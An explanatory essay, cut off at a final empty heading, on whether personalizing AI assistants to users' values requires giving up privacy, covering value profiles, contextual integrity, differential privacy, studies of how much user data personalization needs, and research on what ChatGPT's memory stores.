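# Does personalizing AI to individual values require giving up user privacy?

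## What does it mean to personalize AI to a person's values, and what counts as losing privacy?

Most AI assistants run on a language model trained towards one standard of a good answer. The developer collects people's ratings of sample answers and adjusts the model until its answers score well. This works for questions of fact but less well for advice, where the right answer depends partly on what the person asking cares about. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, criticize this training for overlooking differences in users' values and needs, and a growing line of research tries to adapt models to individuals instead. An adapted system needs some information about each individual, which raises privacy concerns.

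Personalizing AI to a person's values means making its answers and choices follow what that person cares about. Suppose Ruth, whose father has dementia and lives ten minutes away from her, asks an AI assistant whether she should take a better-paid job in another city. Someone who puts career first and someone who puts family first could send the same message, but a good adviser would weigh the facts differently for each of them.

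Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, measure a person's values using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes achievement, power and care for others. People rank these values differently, and the list doesn't class any of them as good or bad. A user reads 57 short descriptions of people and rates, from 1 to 6, how similar each one is to her. Her ratings for each value are averaged and then compared with her overall average, which gives 19 numbers. A profile is whatever a system keeps about one user in order to personalize, and here it consists of those 19 numbers.

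Much of what companies sell as personalization does not adapt AI to a person's values. An assistant can remember a fact about Ruth's life, such as her father's illness, or match the style she likes by keeping its answers short. A job site can predict which vacancy she will click on. But she might open every advertisement for work abroad and still want advice that puts her father first, so even a perfect prediction of her clicks could be a poor guide to her values. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes behaviour prediction, role-play and product recommendation from adapting a model to what its user prefers. Formally, it replaces a score r(x, y) for answer y to request x with a score r(x, y, u) that also depends on the user u. The aims differ too. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan,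 Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists revenue as the goal of advertising systems and sustained engagement as the goal of recommenders.

In practice the categories overlap. That Ruth visits her father every evening is a fact, and it is also evidence of what she values.

### Five steps at which data can move

A personalized assistant handles Ruth's data at five points, and different people could see it at each.

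| Step | What moves in Ruth's case | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Asking or observing | Questionnaire answers, or her chats and clicks | The provider and staff with access; an intruder on her device or account |
| 2. Storing the profile | Notes, past chats or a list of numbers | On a server: the provider, its staff, intruders, and courts that order disclosure. On her phone: anyone who can unlock it, and courts that can compel access |
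| 3. Answering with it | Her request and some or all of the profile | The provider that runs the model, staff who review conversations, and any outside service the assistant contacts |
| 4. Learning across users | Her chats and ratings, or changes to a model computed from them | The provider and its staff; other users, if the trained model gives away what it absorbed |
| 5. Reusing the data | The profile, or conclusions drawn from it | Advertisers and other business partners, the provider's other departments, courts |

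How much privacy a user loses at the first step depends a lot on whether the provider asks about values or observes behaviour. Guan and colleagues note that stated preferences are precise but scarce, because people often can't or won't spell them out, while behavioural signals are plentiful but noisy. Observation also collects much that has nothing to do with values. Where a questionnaire would give the provider 57 ratings, a year of chats gives it the father's diagnosis, Ruth's salary and the name of her employer.

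Storing personal data puts it at risk of exposure. Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* that a software bug at the social network Google+ exposed data on 52.5 million users in 2018. Data is harder to protect while a model is answering a request than while it is stored, because an ordinary model can only use text it receives in readable form. Even a provider that keeps no profile of the user still handles the readable request while the model processes it.

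The fifth step is the only one that Ruth's answer does not require, and it can happen without anyone handing over a file. Karmitsa and colleagues describe an attack on Facebook's advertising platform in which an advertiser defined very narrow audiences, compared how many people each would reach, and could infer traits such as a person's sexual orientation from the differences. A value profile would be unusually useful to reuse. Poole and Jahanbakhsh class it as sensitive personal data, and warn that the profile used to tailor advice to Ruth would equally help someone write messages to persuade her.

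### Three kinds of privacy loss

People who argue about privacy and AI often have different losses in mind. The simplest is readable collection, where the provider stores Ruth's data on its servers in a form it can read. Even if nobody ever looks at it, she then depends on the provider's honesty, its security, and what a court may order it to hand over.

The next kind of privacy loss is leakage through a trained model. Models sometimes memorize passages of their training data. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers recovered hundreds of verbatim passages, including names and contact details, from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The researchers generated large amounts of text and picked out the passages the model had probably memorized. A subtler attack, membership inference, tests whether a particular person's record was in the training data by comparing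 the model's confidence on that record with its confidence on records it wasn't trained on. If the data came from a hospital, a positive result reveals that the person was a patient there.

This kind of memorization differs from an assistant's memory feature, which stores details from past conversations. Ruth can generally view and delete those details. As KC and colleagues point out, she can't do the same with information that training has spread through a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

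Data can also cause harm when it is used outside the setting where someone disclosed it, even if no stranger reads it and no model leaks it. Ruth mentions her father's dementia while asking for advice. A month later she asks the assistant to draft a letter to her new employer, and the draft brings up her caring duties. KC and colleagues construct a longer example in which, by their account, each step is lawful on its own. National law entitles a cancer survivor not to tell insurers about the old diagnosis. The survivor talks to a chatbot about fear of the illness returning, and the chatbot later helps fill in an insurance form. Its draft never mentions cancer, but it refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk.

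The standard theory of this third kind is contextual integrity, which ties privacy to the norms of the setting in which information moves. Nissenbaum (2004) proposed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* as a benchmark for judging public surveillance. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes these norms by five parameters: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and on what terms it passes. In the letter to the employer, the recipient and the terms have changed, but the information is the same.

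Whether personalization requires giving up privacy depends a good deal on what privacy means. If it means secrecy, Ruth gives some up as soon as she tells the assistant anything, so the answer is yes by definition. Nissenbaum rejects that framing. She argues that people who speak of trading privacy for utility assume that privacy means stopping information, whereas a flow that fits the norms of its setting doesn't reduce privacy. On her account, Ruth can tell an assistant a great deal without losing privacy, provided the information goes only where those norms allow.

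Critics raise two objections to Nissenbaum's theory. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) argues that it covers only meaningful items such as a person's age, and so misses browsing traces and facts that software infers from other data. Nissenbaum concedes that her norms don't cover raw mouse clicks or location coordinates, because these have no evident meaning, but maintains that the theory can handle inferred information. Her norms would therefore cover a value profile that software inferred from clicks, but not the clicks themselves. The second objection is that a theory based on established norms can excuse a bad practice once it becomes common. Nissenbaum's definition requires norms to be legitimate, which leaves room to condemn a common practice, but someone then has to judge whether the norms are legitimate.

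The norms for assistants are still forming. Participants in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) had detailed views on what the assistant might do with what they told it, but much less detailed views about the company behind it. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), it is contested whether the theory needs revision for AI agents that act across many services at once.

### Differential privacy

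For leakage there is a mathematical standard. Differential privacy limits how much a published result, such as a statistic or a trained model, can depend on any one person's data. Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset with one person's data added or removed. A randomized procedure A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

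In words, any outcome is about as likely with Ruth's data as without it. The procedure achieves this by adding random noise. The number ε, the privacy budget, sets how close the two probabilities must be. Ignoring δ, ε = 1 lets a probability change by a factor of at most about 2.7, and ε = 8 by a factor of about 3,000. So if a harmful result had a 1 in 10,000 chance without Ruth's data, including her data could raise that to about 2.7 in 10,000 at ε = 1, but to nearly 30% at ε = 8. These are worst-case limits, and the real change may be far smaller. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US standards institute NIST that became final in 2025, reports a consensus that ε up to 1 gives strong protection in most cases. Near and Darais write that above 1, the protection depends heavily on the situation.

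The small number δ allows for failure. A procedure that published the whole record of one person chosen at random from n people would still satisfy the formula with δ slightly above 1/n, so Karmitsa and colleagues advise keeping δ far below 1/n.

The protection a quoted ε provides also depends on how many analyses use the data and what the guarantee covers. Privacy losses add up, so ten analyses of the same data at ε = 0.1 each can bring the total to ε = 1. The guarantee may cover a whole person or only a single record. If it covers single messages at ε = 0.1 and Ruth has written a hundred messages about her father, the limit for all of them together is ε = 10.

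It also matters who adds the noise. In the central version, a trusted organization collects the true data and adds noise to what it publishes. In the local version, each person adds noise before sending anything. Karmitsa and colleagues give the example of a survey asking 1,000 people, 600 of whom have a certain illness, whether they have it. Under the central version, the organization counts 600 and might publish 598. Under the local version, each person flips a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and on tails flips again and lets the second flip decide the answer. About 550 people then report "yes", and nobody can tell whether a given "yes" is a truthful answer or came from the coin. The organization can still estimate the illness rate by subtracting the roughly 250 "yes" reports expected from the second flip, which leaves about 300 out of some 500 truthful answers, or 60%.

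The coin method has an ε of about 1.1, and its estimate will typically miss the true count by around 27 people. Central noise at the same ε would typically miss by one or two. Removing the need to trust the organization therefore makes the estimate less accurate, which matters most for small groups.

Differential privacy leaves many privacy concerns unaddressed. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2013) give the example of a medical study that finds smoking causes cancer, after which a smoker's insurance premium rises. By their definition, the study has not violated his privacy, because it would have reached the same finding without him. Similarly, a company could infer Ruth's values from patterns in other people's data without breaching any guarantee. The central version also doesn't stop the company from collecting readable data, and Near and Darais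 warn that a breach of the raw data nullifies the guarantee. The local version does protect against the collector, but neither version addresses whether a disclosed fact is used in a way that suits its setting. *Models Matter* finds that existing explanations of differential privacy fail to give people accurate expectations, which differ between the central and local versions.

The formula is also difficult to apply to personalization, because an answer that would be almost equally likely without Ruth's data is hardly personalized to her. Joint differential privacy, a variant that researchers have applied to recommenders, addresses this by limiting what others can learn about her while letting her own results depend fully on her data.

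Other techniques change where the data is stored or who can read it. In federated learning, the provider sends a shared model to users' devices and combines the changes they return, so the raw data stays on the devices. With on-device processing, Ruth's phone or computer stores the profile and runs the model itself. A trusted execution environment is server hardware that isolates a computation from the server's operator and can prove which software it runs.

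### The shared part and the personal part

A personalized system has two parts. The shared part is what the system learns from many people and uses for everyone, such as how to use language and what to consider in a job offer. The personal part describes Ruth and is used only for her.

In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method, a shared classifier gives each of the 19 values a relevance score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for Ruth's request. The system multiplies each score by the matching number in her profile and keeps the two values with the highest products. In an invented example, her profile has care for others at +1.2, achievement at +0.4 and security at +0.3, and the classifier scores their relevance at 1, 1 and 0.5. The products are 1.2, 0.4 and 0.15, so the system instructs the model to give weight to care and achievement. For a user with the first two profile numbers reversed, achievement would rank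 first. The classifier is the same for both users and does not need access to either profile.

Guan and colleagues list other forms that personal parts can take: text placed in the prompt, encoded lists of numbers, searchable databases and adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained for one user while the main model stays fixed. It typically amounts to less than 1% of the model's parameters.

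The two parts raise different privacy problems. Building the shared part takes data from many people, and the danger is that the provider collects it in readable form or that the finished model leaks it. The personal part needs only Ruth's data, and no one else needs to hold it. Her phone could keep the 19 numbers, receive the relevance scores, do the multiplication and send back the names of two values. The provider would then learn two of her priorities per request instead of the whole profile, although many requests would gradually reveal the rest.

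How cleanly a system separates into shared and personal parts depends on its design. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that the same situation may raise different values for different people, and suggest that future systems could personalize the relevance scores too. That would move some of the work from the shared part to the personal one, and the system would need to know more about Ruth.

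## How much does a system need to know about one person?

Poole and Jahanbakhsh's questionnaire uses 57 ratings to describe a person's values. Some other methods use only three to twenty choices per user, because they rely mostly on the shared part of the system. Researchers have mostly tested these short profiles on predicting which of two answers a person will prefer. Predicting someone's values is harder, and the results are weaker.

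### Learning preferences from fifteen choices

A reward model scores answers by how much someone would prefer them. Building one in the standard way takes thousands of rated answers, far more than any single user will provide. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called PReF that needs far fewer. It assumes that people's preferences differ along a small number of dimensions, so the system only has to find out where a new user lies on each.

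The developers first collect choices from many people who have compared the same pairs of answers. They arrange the choices in a table with one row per person and one column per pair, and fit two sets of numbers to it. The first set, φ, contains each answer's score on each dimension, which a neural network computes from the request and the answer. The second, λ, contains each person's weight for each dimension. Nobody picks the dimensions in advance. When Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label them afterwards, the labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

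Fitting the φ and λ values together is unstable, partly because doubling every φ and halving every λ leaves the predictions unchanged. PReF therefore starts with a standard method for splitting a table into two factors, then refines the result while penalizing large values of λ.

The chance that a user prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

P = σ(λ · (φ₁ − φ₂)), where σ(w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

Suppose there are two dimensions, warmth and detail, and Ruth's weights are λ = (0.8, −0.2). She likes warm answers and slightly dislikes detailed ones. Answer 1 scores higher than answer 2 by 1 on warmth and by 0.5 on detail, so φ₁ − φ₂ = (1, 0.5). The weighted sum is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, which gives Ruth a σ(0.7) ≈ 67% chance of preferring answer 1. For a user with the two weights swapped, λ = (−0.2, 0.8), the sum is 0.2 and the chance is about 55%. The scores φ are the same for both users, and only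 λ is personal.

For a new user, the scores φ are already fixed, so estimating λ from her choices is ordinary logistic regression. To choose the most informative questions, PReF keeps a matrix H that records how much the questions so far have revealed in each direction. A comparison with difference d = φ₁ − φ₂ adds p(1 − p)·ddᵀ to H, where p is the predicted chance that the user picks answer 1. The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when the two answers are equally likely to be picked and falls towards zero as the choice becomes more predictable. PReF finds the direction in which H is smallest, and the language model writes two answers that differ in that direction.

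If H starts at 1 on both of Ruth's dimensions, four comparisons that each differ by 1 on warmth alone raise the warmth entry to at most 2. The detail entry stays at 1, so the next pair should differ in detail. Shenfeld and colleagues found in tests that 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. They say a new user has to answer 10 to 20 questions.

They also tried the method on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer picked the better of two answers to each of 30 requests. The system learned from the first 15 choices. In the other 15 comparisons, one answer was the default from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and the other was adapted to the volunteer, who didn't know about the switch. The volunteers preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time. (The match with Ruth's 67% is a coincidence.) With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from 57% to 77%,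 so the benefit is probably real but could be small.

Fifteen choices between two options disclose at most 15 bits of information, less than a computer uses to store two letters. Choices can also be more useful than self-description. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two on PRISM, a dataset of ratings of AI answers by about 1,500 people around the world, to which they had added simulated ratings. As judged by a language model, answers based on instructions that participants had written for the AI beat unpersonalized ones 62% of the time, while answers from PReF, which used five choices per user, did so 77% of the time.

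The volunteers' result is mostly about style, though. The dimensions came from simulated users with traits such as a liking for short or long answers, and PReF can measure a person only along dimensions it already has. If two answers to Ruth's question about the job differ only in how much weight they give her father, and no dimension captures that difference, then φ₁ − φ₂ is zero and the formula gives 50% for every user, however many more questions they answer. Adding dimensions could capture more differences, but each one takes more answers to estimate. On PRISM, with 40 answers per user, the gains flattened out beyond about six dimensions.

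The questions don't have to adapt to the user. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) gives everyone the same questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions and learns 20 weights per person, one for each feature of the responses. A language model proposes these features after reading the questions and possible responses, without seeing anyone's choices. The user's choices can stay on her device, which then fine-tunes the model for her. This design is attractive for privacy, but the users in the paper's two datasets are simulated: ten fantasy characters, and eight combinations of preferences about expertise, length and tone.

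### When more data stops helping

Several studies from 2026 measure what happens as a system gets more data about one user. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model that scores candidate answers for a particular user. The model reads a few of the user's past choices, describes what the user seems to want in the present situation, and turns that description into scoring criteria. Each past choice is a preference pair, meaning a request with the answer the user preferred and one the user rejected. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models, the reward model picked the answer the user preferred 59.8% of the time with one pair, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four.

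Zhang and colleagues suggest that three choices give the model enough to check for consistency, while one may be a one-off and two can't establish a pattern. The test set had 131 users, so the threshold of three may not hold elsewhere.

An ordinary reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on the same population, without any information about the individual, reached 67.2%. It differs in design from the personalized model, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that personalizing with one or two pairs did worse than not personalizing, and that three pairs added between five and six percentage points. On PRISM, the gain over the ordinary model was only two points, from 63.3% to 65.3%.

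Other people's choices can replace some of the user's own. Using only the preferences of eight similar users, the model scored answers with 66.9% accuracy on the Chatbot Arena data and 57.7% on PRISM. On Chatbot Arena, averaging 16 scoring attempts based on the user's own choices gave 73.9%, and adding scores from eight similar users raised this to 75.9%. With 16 similar users instead of eight, accuracy fell to 72.6%, presumably because the extra people resembled the user less.

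Demographic data did surprisingly little to help a language model predict which answer a user preferred in a preliminary test on part of PRISM. With no information about the user, the model picked the preferred answer 62.4% of the time. Adding the user's age, gender, employment, education, religion, ethnicity, location and a few similar facts brought it to 63.3%. A short statement of how the user wanted the AI to respond brought it to 64.2%. The differences are small, but they give a provider little reason to collect the more sensitive data for this purpose.

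A single record about a person can make a system's predictions less accurate than having no record at all. In *MoF*, Park (2026) reports how accurately a language model predicted the number of stars a person gave a product. With no history, its average error was 0.50 stars. The error rose to 0.73 with one randomly chosen earlier review, then fell to 0.52 with two and 0.43 with four.

Using too many records can also make an assistant's output worse. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that search a user's history for relevant records and add them to the prompt. It used six tasks from a standard benchmark, including tagging films, predicting product ratings and writing headlines in the user's style. The quality index in the table combines the scores on all six.

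| Past records in the prompt | Quality index | Share of cases made worse by the records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.15 | 0% (baseline) |
| 1 | 97.56 | 13.2% |
| 3 | 98.45 | 18.6% |
| 5 | 98.71 | 23.2% |
| 10 | 97.93 | 31.7% |

The first record produced more than half of the total improvement. Quality peaked at five records, and with ten, the records made the result worse in almost a third of cases. Later records tend to repeat or conflict with what the model already has. Liu and colleagues' method, ENOUGH, picks records one at a time and stops when it predicts another won't be worth including. Sometimes it picks none. It lowered the share of cases made worse to 15% and used a little over half as much text as the five-record profile.

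Even when the prompt is short, the stored history may be long. The five records came from histories that averaged between 16 and 205 records, depending on the task, and the system has to search the history to find the relevant ones. ENOUGH reduces what the model reads for each answer, but it doesn't establish how much data has to be stored or who has to store it.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the records helped because they were the user's own. They replaced a record with one from another person, matched for task, subject matter, relevance to the request, length and, where known, date. On a scale where quality with the user's own profile is 100, quality was 99.1 with the matched record, 98.5 with a random person's record, and 98.0 when they replaced the whole profile.

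So part of a record's value doesn't depend on whose it is. A good headline for a similar article helps a model write headlines no matter who wrote it, and a provider could get that benefit from published or volunteered examples. But the user's own data mattered more than the score of 99.1 out of 100 suggests. With no profile at all, quality was about 96 on a similar scale, so the entire history added only a few points, and the swap lost a noticeable part of them. On a more sensitive measure, the increase in the model's probability of producing the correct response for that user, the swap removed about 40% of the profile's gain.

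The test also left out the one record in eight that had no good match, and those records may be the ones that distinguish a person. Liu and colleagues describe the result as an effect on one fixed model and make no causal claim about users. None of the six tasks concerns values. A stranger's film tag may work nearly as well as Ruth's, but a stranger's decision about an ageing parent could be the opposite of hers. The replacement records are also somebody's personal data, so using them shifts the loss of privacy to other people.

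A model can personalize better from the same history if it is also given general factors that make a response suit a user. In *PersonaFactor*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain why a response suited a particular user in each of 66,018 examples. They grouped the explanations into 13 factors, such as whether an answer respects the user's practical constraints or fits what the user already knows. On a benchmark of personalized questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.49 without any history and 0.65 with relevant records from the user's past. Adding the same 13 factors for every user raised the score to 0.74 without any further personal data, and selecting the factors that mattered for each request raised it to 0.76. The gains were much smaller for an 8-billion-parameter model. The factors indicate what to look for, but the model still needs the history for evidence about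 the person. In a test with the smaller model, quality rose quickly over the first few history items and then levelled off.

### What recommenders can do without

Earlier research on recommender systems reached a similar result, prompted by the EU's legal requirement of data minimization, which limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) made that standard measurable by tying necessity to recommendation quality.

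One study used about 2,500 users of the film site MovieLens, each with at least 45 ratings, and hid most of the ratings of some users from the recommender. The recommender then predicted ratings it hadn't seen, based on how similar users rated each film. Its typical error was 0.915 stars with all the available ratings, 0.963 with 15 ratings picked at random for each user (about 5% higher), and 1.062 with a single rating (16% higher). Even one rating gives usable predictions because the system can still use other people's ratings of the film.

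The error depended heavily on which ratings the system kept. With seven ratings of films that most other users had also rated, the error was 0.966, about the same as with 15 random ratings. Films that many people have rated probably make it easier to find similar users.

These are averages, and Biega and colleagues found that they hide substantial losses for some individuals. They distinguish a global standard, which requires average quality to stay close to what full data would give, from a per-user standard, which requires this for each person. A recommender could meet the global standard while serving people with unusual tastes badly. The per-user standard protects them, but Biega and colleagues' version sets the same number of ratings for all users, so everyone must disclose as much as is needed for the person who is hardest to predict.

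Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, look for the smallest part of each user's history that keeps recommendation quality above a chosen fraction, such as 90%, of what the full history gives. Their algorithm starts with the full history and repeatedly removes the item whose removal lowers quality least, stopping when any further removal would take quality below the limit. They found that large reductions were possible without a significant loss of quality, though the size of the reduction depended on the recommender, the quality target and the user. People with long histories could often lose a greater share of them. Some histories were hard to reduce, probably because those users' preferences were more complex. They conclude that a universal standard for how much data is necessary would be difficult to apply.

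This method has to examine the full history to find which parts are unnecessary, so a provider can use it to decide what to delete only after collecting the data. To keep Ruth's full history from being collected, her own device would have to make the selection.

The same problem arises with what people type to an assistant. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a search for the smallest disclosure that still gets a useful answer from a particular model. How much of a prompt could be left out varied between models, so a rule tuned to one may withhold too much or too little from another. The search provides a benchmark for how little a user could disclose, and the paper calls for methods that could run on the user's device and predict the search's result.

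### From preferences to values

All of these studies measure preferences, such as which answer someone picks or which film someone likes. Values have to be inferred from those preferences, and the same evidence often fits several values. Suppose Ruth prefers the answer that tells her to ask the new employer about remote work. She may want to stay near her father, or she may dislike moving house. If her father moved into a care home in the new employer's city, these two explanations would call for different advice, and advice based on the wrong one would fail.

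*Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) tests a more direct version of the inference. Its dataset, IndieValueCatalog, comes from the World Values Survey, which asks people in more than 70 countries about subjects such as family, religion, politics and trust. The researchers turned the answers of about 93,000 people to 253 questions into plain statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". A model reads 50 to 200 statements that one person agreed with, then predicts that person's position on 39 other questions. The table gives the results for 800 people kept out of training, with answers grouped into broad positions such as satisfied and dissatisfied.

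| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o with no information about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o with demographic facts only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o with 50 of the person's statements | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o with 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% |
| The most common answer among other people | 65.0% |
| The answers of the people who most resemble this person | 73.7% |
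| A small model trained on other people's answers, with 200 of the person's statements | 74.7% |

Given 200 statements about a person, GPT-4o did worse than a rule that always picks the most popular answer. Increasing the number of statements from 50 to 200 raised its score by three points. A much smaller model trained on other people's answers scored eleven points higher than GPT-4o with the same 200 statements. GPT-4o mainly lacked information about which values tend to go together across people, and that information belongs to the shared part. Newer models may have more of it.

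Knowing the individual still matters. The best model beat the most popular answer by almost ten points, but it needed other people's data and a good deal of the person's own, and it still got about one judgment in four wrong. That error rate is high for a decision like Ruth's, where a single value may determine her choice, so an assistant would do better to ask her about that value than to infer it.

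Demographic facts helped more here than in Zhang and colleagues' test. On their own, they helped GPT-4o about as much as 50 statements did, but adding them to the statements made no statistically significant difference. Jiang and colleagues warn that relying on demographics alone risks stereotyping, since it assigns Ruth the typical values of people of her age, sex and country.

This test was also favourable in one respect, because the evidence already consisted of statements about values. A system working from clicks, or from choices between two drafts of an email, would first have to infer the person's values from that behaviour.

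The results have both good and bad implications for privacy. If a good shared part can predict three quarters of someone's value judgments from a sample of them, the user doesn't have to disclose the rest. But the provider can then infer the rest, including views on religion or politics that the user chose not to mention.

The length of a profile is a poor measure of its sensitivity. A leaked profile of six numbers about style would reveal little about Ruth, but one with fifty statements about her faith, family and politics could seriously harm her.

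### Where short profiles fail

Values change, and a short profile can go out of date without the system detecting it. PReF's formula for estimating λ weights last year's answers the same as today's. If Ruth's father dies, the choices she made while caring for him will still steer the system's advice towards staying put. The survey behind IndieValueCatalog can't show how common such shifts are because it is a static set of answers to abstract questions, a limitation that Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. But a short profile is easy to replace. Ruth could answer fifteen new questions in a few minutes, while a provider that relies on years of chats has to work out which of them still apply.

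Unusual situations are harder because the same person can want different things in different settings, and a handful of past choices may not include the relevant one. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the criteria a model inferred for one PRISM user included creativity and variety for a request about music, but a willingness to explore several philosophical views for a question about moral responsibility. Three earlier choices about music would have been little help with the moral question. Unusual people pose a similar difficulty, because a system that knows little about them fills the gaps with other people's preferences. When Zhang and colleagues grouped PRISM users by similarity, their model's accuracy ranged from 58% in the worst group to 75% in the best.

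Some tasks need facts that no profile of preferences contains. If Ruth asks the assistant to find a time for a job interview that doesn't clash with her father's hospital appointments, it has to read her calendar. If she wants a reply to the recruiter's last message, it has to read the message. Knowing that she puts family first doesn't help with either task. But the assistant needs only a few entries for a few seconds and doesn't have to keep them, although it may store them anyway.

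Every short profile in these studies also depends on data from many other people. PReF needs different users to judge the same pairs of answers. Most existing datasets don't include such judgments, so Shenfeld and colleagues used simulated users to supply much of this data. They found that the shared dimensions improved as they added more users and more pairs. The best IndieValueCatalog model learned from up to 1,600 people per question. Thonet and colleagues' questionnaire is the closest to an exception because its features don't require data on anyone's choices. But GPT-4o proposed those features, and its developer trained it on text and ratings from a great many people. In Biega and colleagues' experiment, the recommender cut the data on 30% of its users but still relied on the full histories of the other 70%. Whether a provider can learn the shared part without gathering such data in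 readable form is a separate technical question.

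## What do current assistants store about their users?

Fifteen well-chosen answers can be enough to learn some of a person's preferences, but commercial assistants keep far more than that. ChatGPT, the most widely used, stores each user's past chats on OpenAI's servers unless the user deletes them. It also keeps a memory of details from those chats. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region.

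Outsiders can't normally see what an assistant's memory contains, so two research teams asked ChatGPT users to download their own data and donate it.

### Who writes the entries

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 ChatGPT users, nearly all from Europe and the United States, who had requested their data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The files recorded each memory ChatGPT saved and the message just before it. They contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 users.

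Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message in which the researchers detected a request to remember something. The system created the rest without one. By GPT-4o's labels, 28% of the entries held personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% held data that the law specially protects, such as health information. About 52% held psychological information, mostly about what the user wanted or hoped for. One example describes a user's fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions.

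Entries like that last one show that ChatGPT's memory of an ordinary user can already contain part of a value profile, which the user may never have decided to create. They don't prove that ChatGPT stores too much, because an assistant that followed Ruth's values would need such entries.

The paper also reports that 84% of the memories were grounded in what users had said, but this figure measures how many of an entry's words also appear in the user's history, which includes memories the system had saved earlier. When the researchers compared entries only with the user's messages in the same conversation, the overlap was 63%. They also asked GPT-4o whether each entry followed from the full history, and it rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak or no support. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved that the user liked Nirvana.

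The sample is small, and the participants came from a website that recruits people for paid studies. The researchers detected requests by searching for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", so they could have missed someone who wrote "from now on, use British spelling". The GDPR labels are even less reliable. On a sample of 100 entries, GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators 74% of the time on average, so the true share could be well above or below 28%. (For the psychological labels, agreement was 93%.) The legal definition also covers any information relating to an identifiable person, which arguably includes every entry attached to a user's account.

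In a larger study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) found almost the same figure for automatic entries. They examined health information in the chats and memories of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, searching for requests in several languages and allowing for misspellings.

| | Dash and colleagues | Zaman and Hoque |
|---|---|---|
| Users with memory entries | 65 | 766 |
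| Memory entries | 2,050 | 7,051 |
| Entries with no detected request | 96% | 95% |
| Entries with health information | About 4% | 41% or 18%, depending on the measure |

The agreement on automatic entries is fairly strong evidence because the two groups of users have little in common, although both studies depend on keywords. The health figures are much less certain. Of the entries that Zaman and Hoque's model classed as health disclosures, 62% were in a category for details such as age, gender or occupation given as context for a health question. The same model scored every entry for risk and gave 82% of them the lowest score, which it was instructed to use only for text with no personal health data. By that measure, 18% of entries contained personal health data, less than half of the headline figure.

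Zaman and Hoque argue that memory turns passing complaints into lasting traits. Their example is an entry saying that a user has a persistent dry cough and a low evening fever, which would be misleading a month later. Their counts don't support their further claim that memory disproportionately keeps the most dangerous details, since about 3.6% of both conversations and memory entries scored as high or extreme risk.

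### How this compares with OpenAI's description

OpenAI has said that it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information on its own initiative. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* gives health details as an example and makes an exception for users who explicitly ask. Dash and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with this. About 140 of the 2,050 entries (7 percent) contained specially protected data, but only 84 entries of any kind followed a detected request. Even if all 84 contained such data, about 60 protected entries would have been stored without a detected request, assuming that the labels are roughly right. The current help page is more cautious and warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

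The charge against OpenAI is weaker on automatic saving. Zaman and Hoque see a contradiction between their 95% figure and OpenAI's assurance that users control what ChatGPT remembers. But Dash and colleagues point out that the same OpenAI page also disclosed that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked. A reader could still easily have thought that ChatGPT normally saved details on request.

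Since then, automatic creation has become the official design. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a background process that builds memory from many chats and keeps revising it without explicit requests. Both studies cover the older system, in which users could read a list of separate entries. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026 ChatGPT showed a summary by default instead of the list, and that downloaded data no longer seemed to include the entries. If so, researchers can't repeat either study on the new system. Zaman and Hoque also found no comparable record in downloads from Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, which both have memory features, so the evidence about who writes the entries comes only from ChatGPT.

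### What a court can demand

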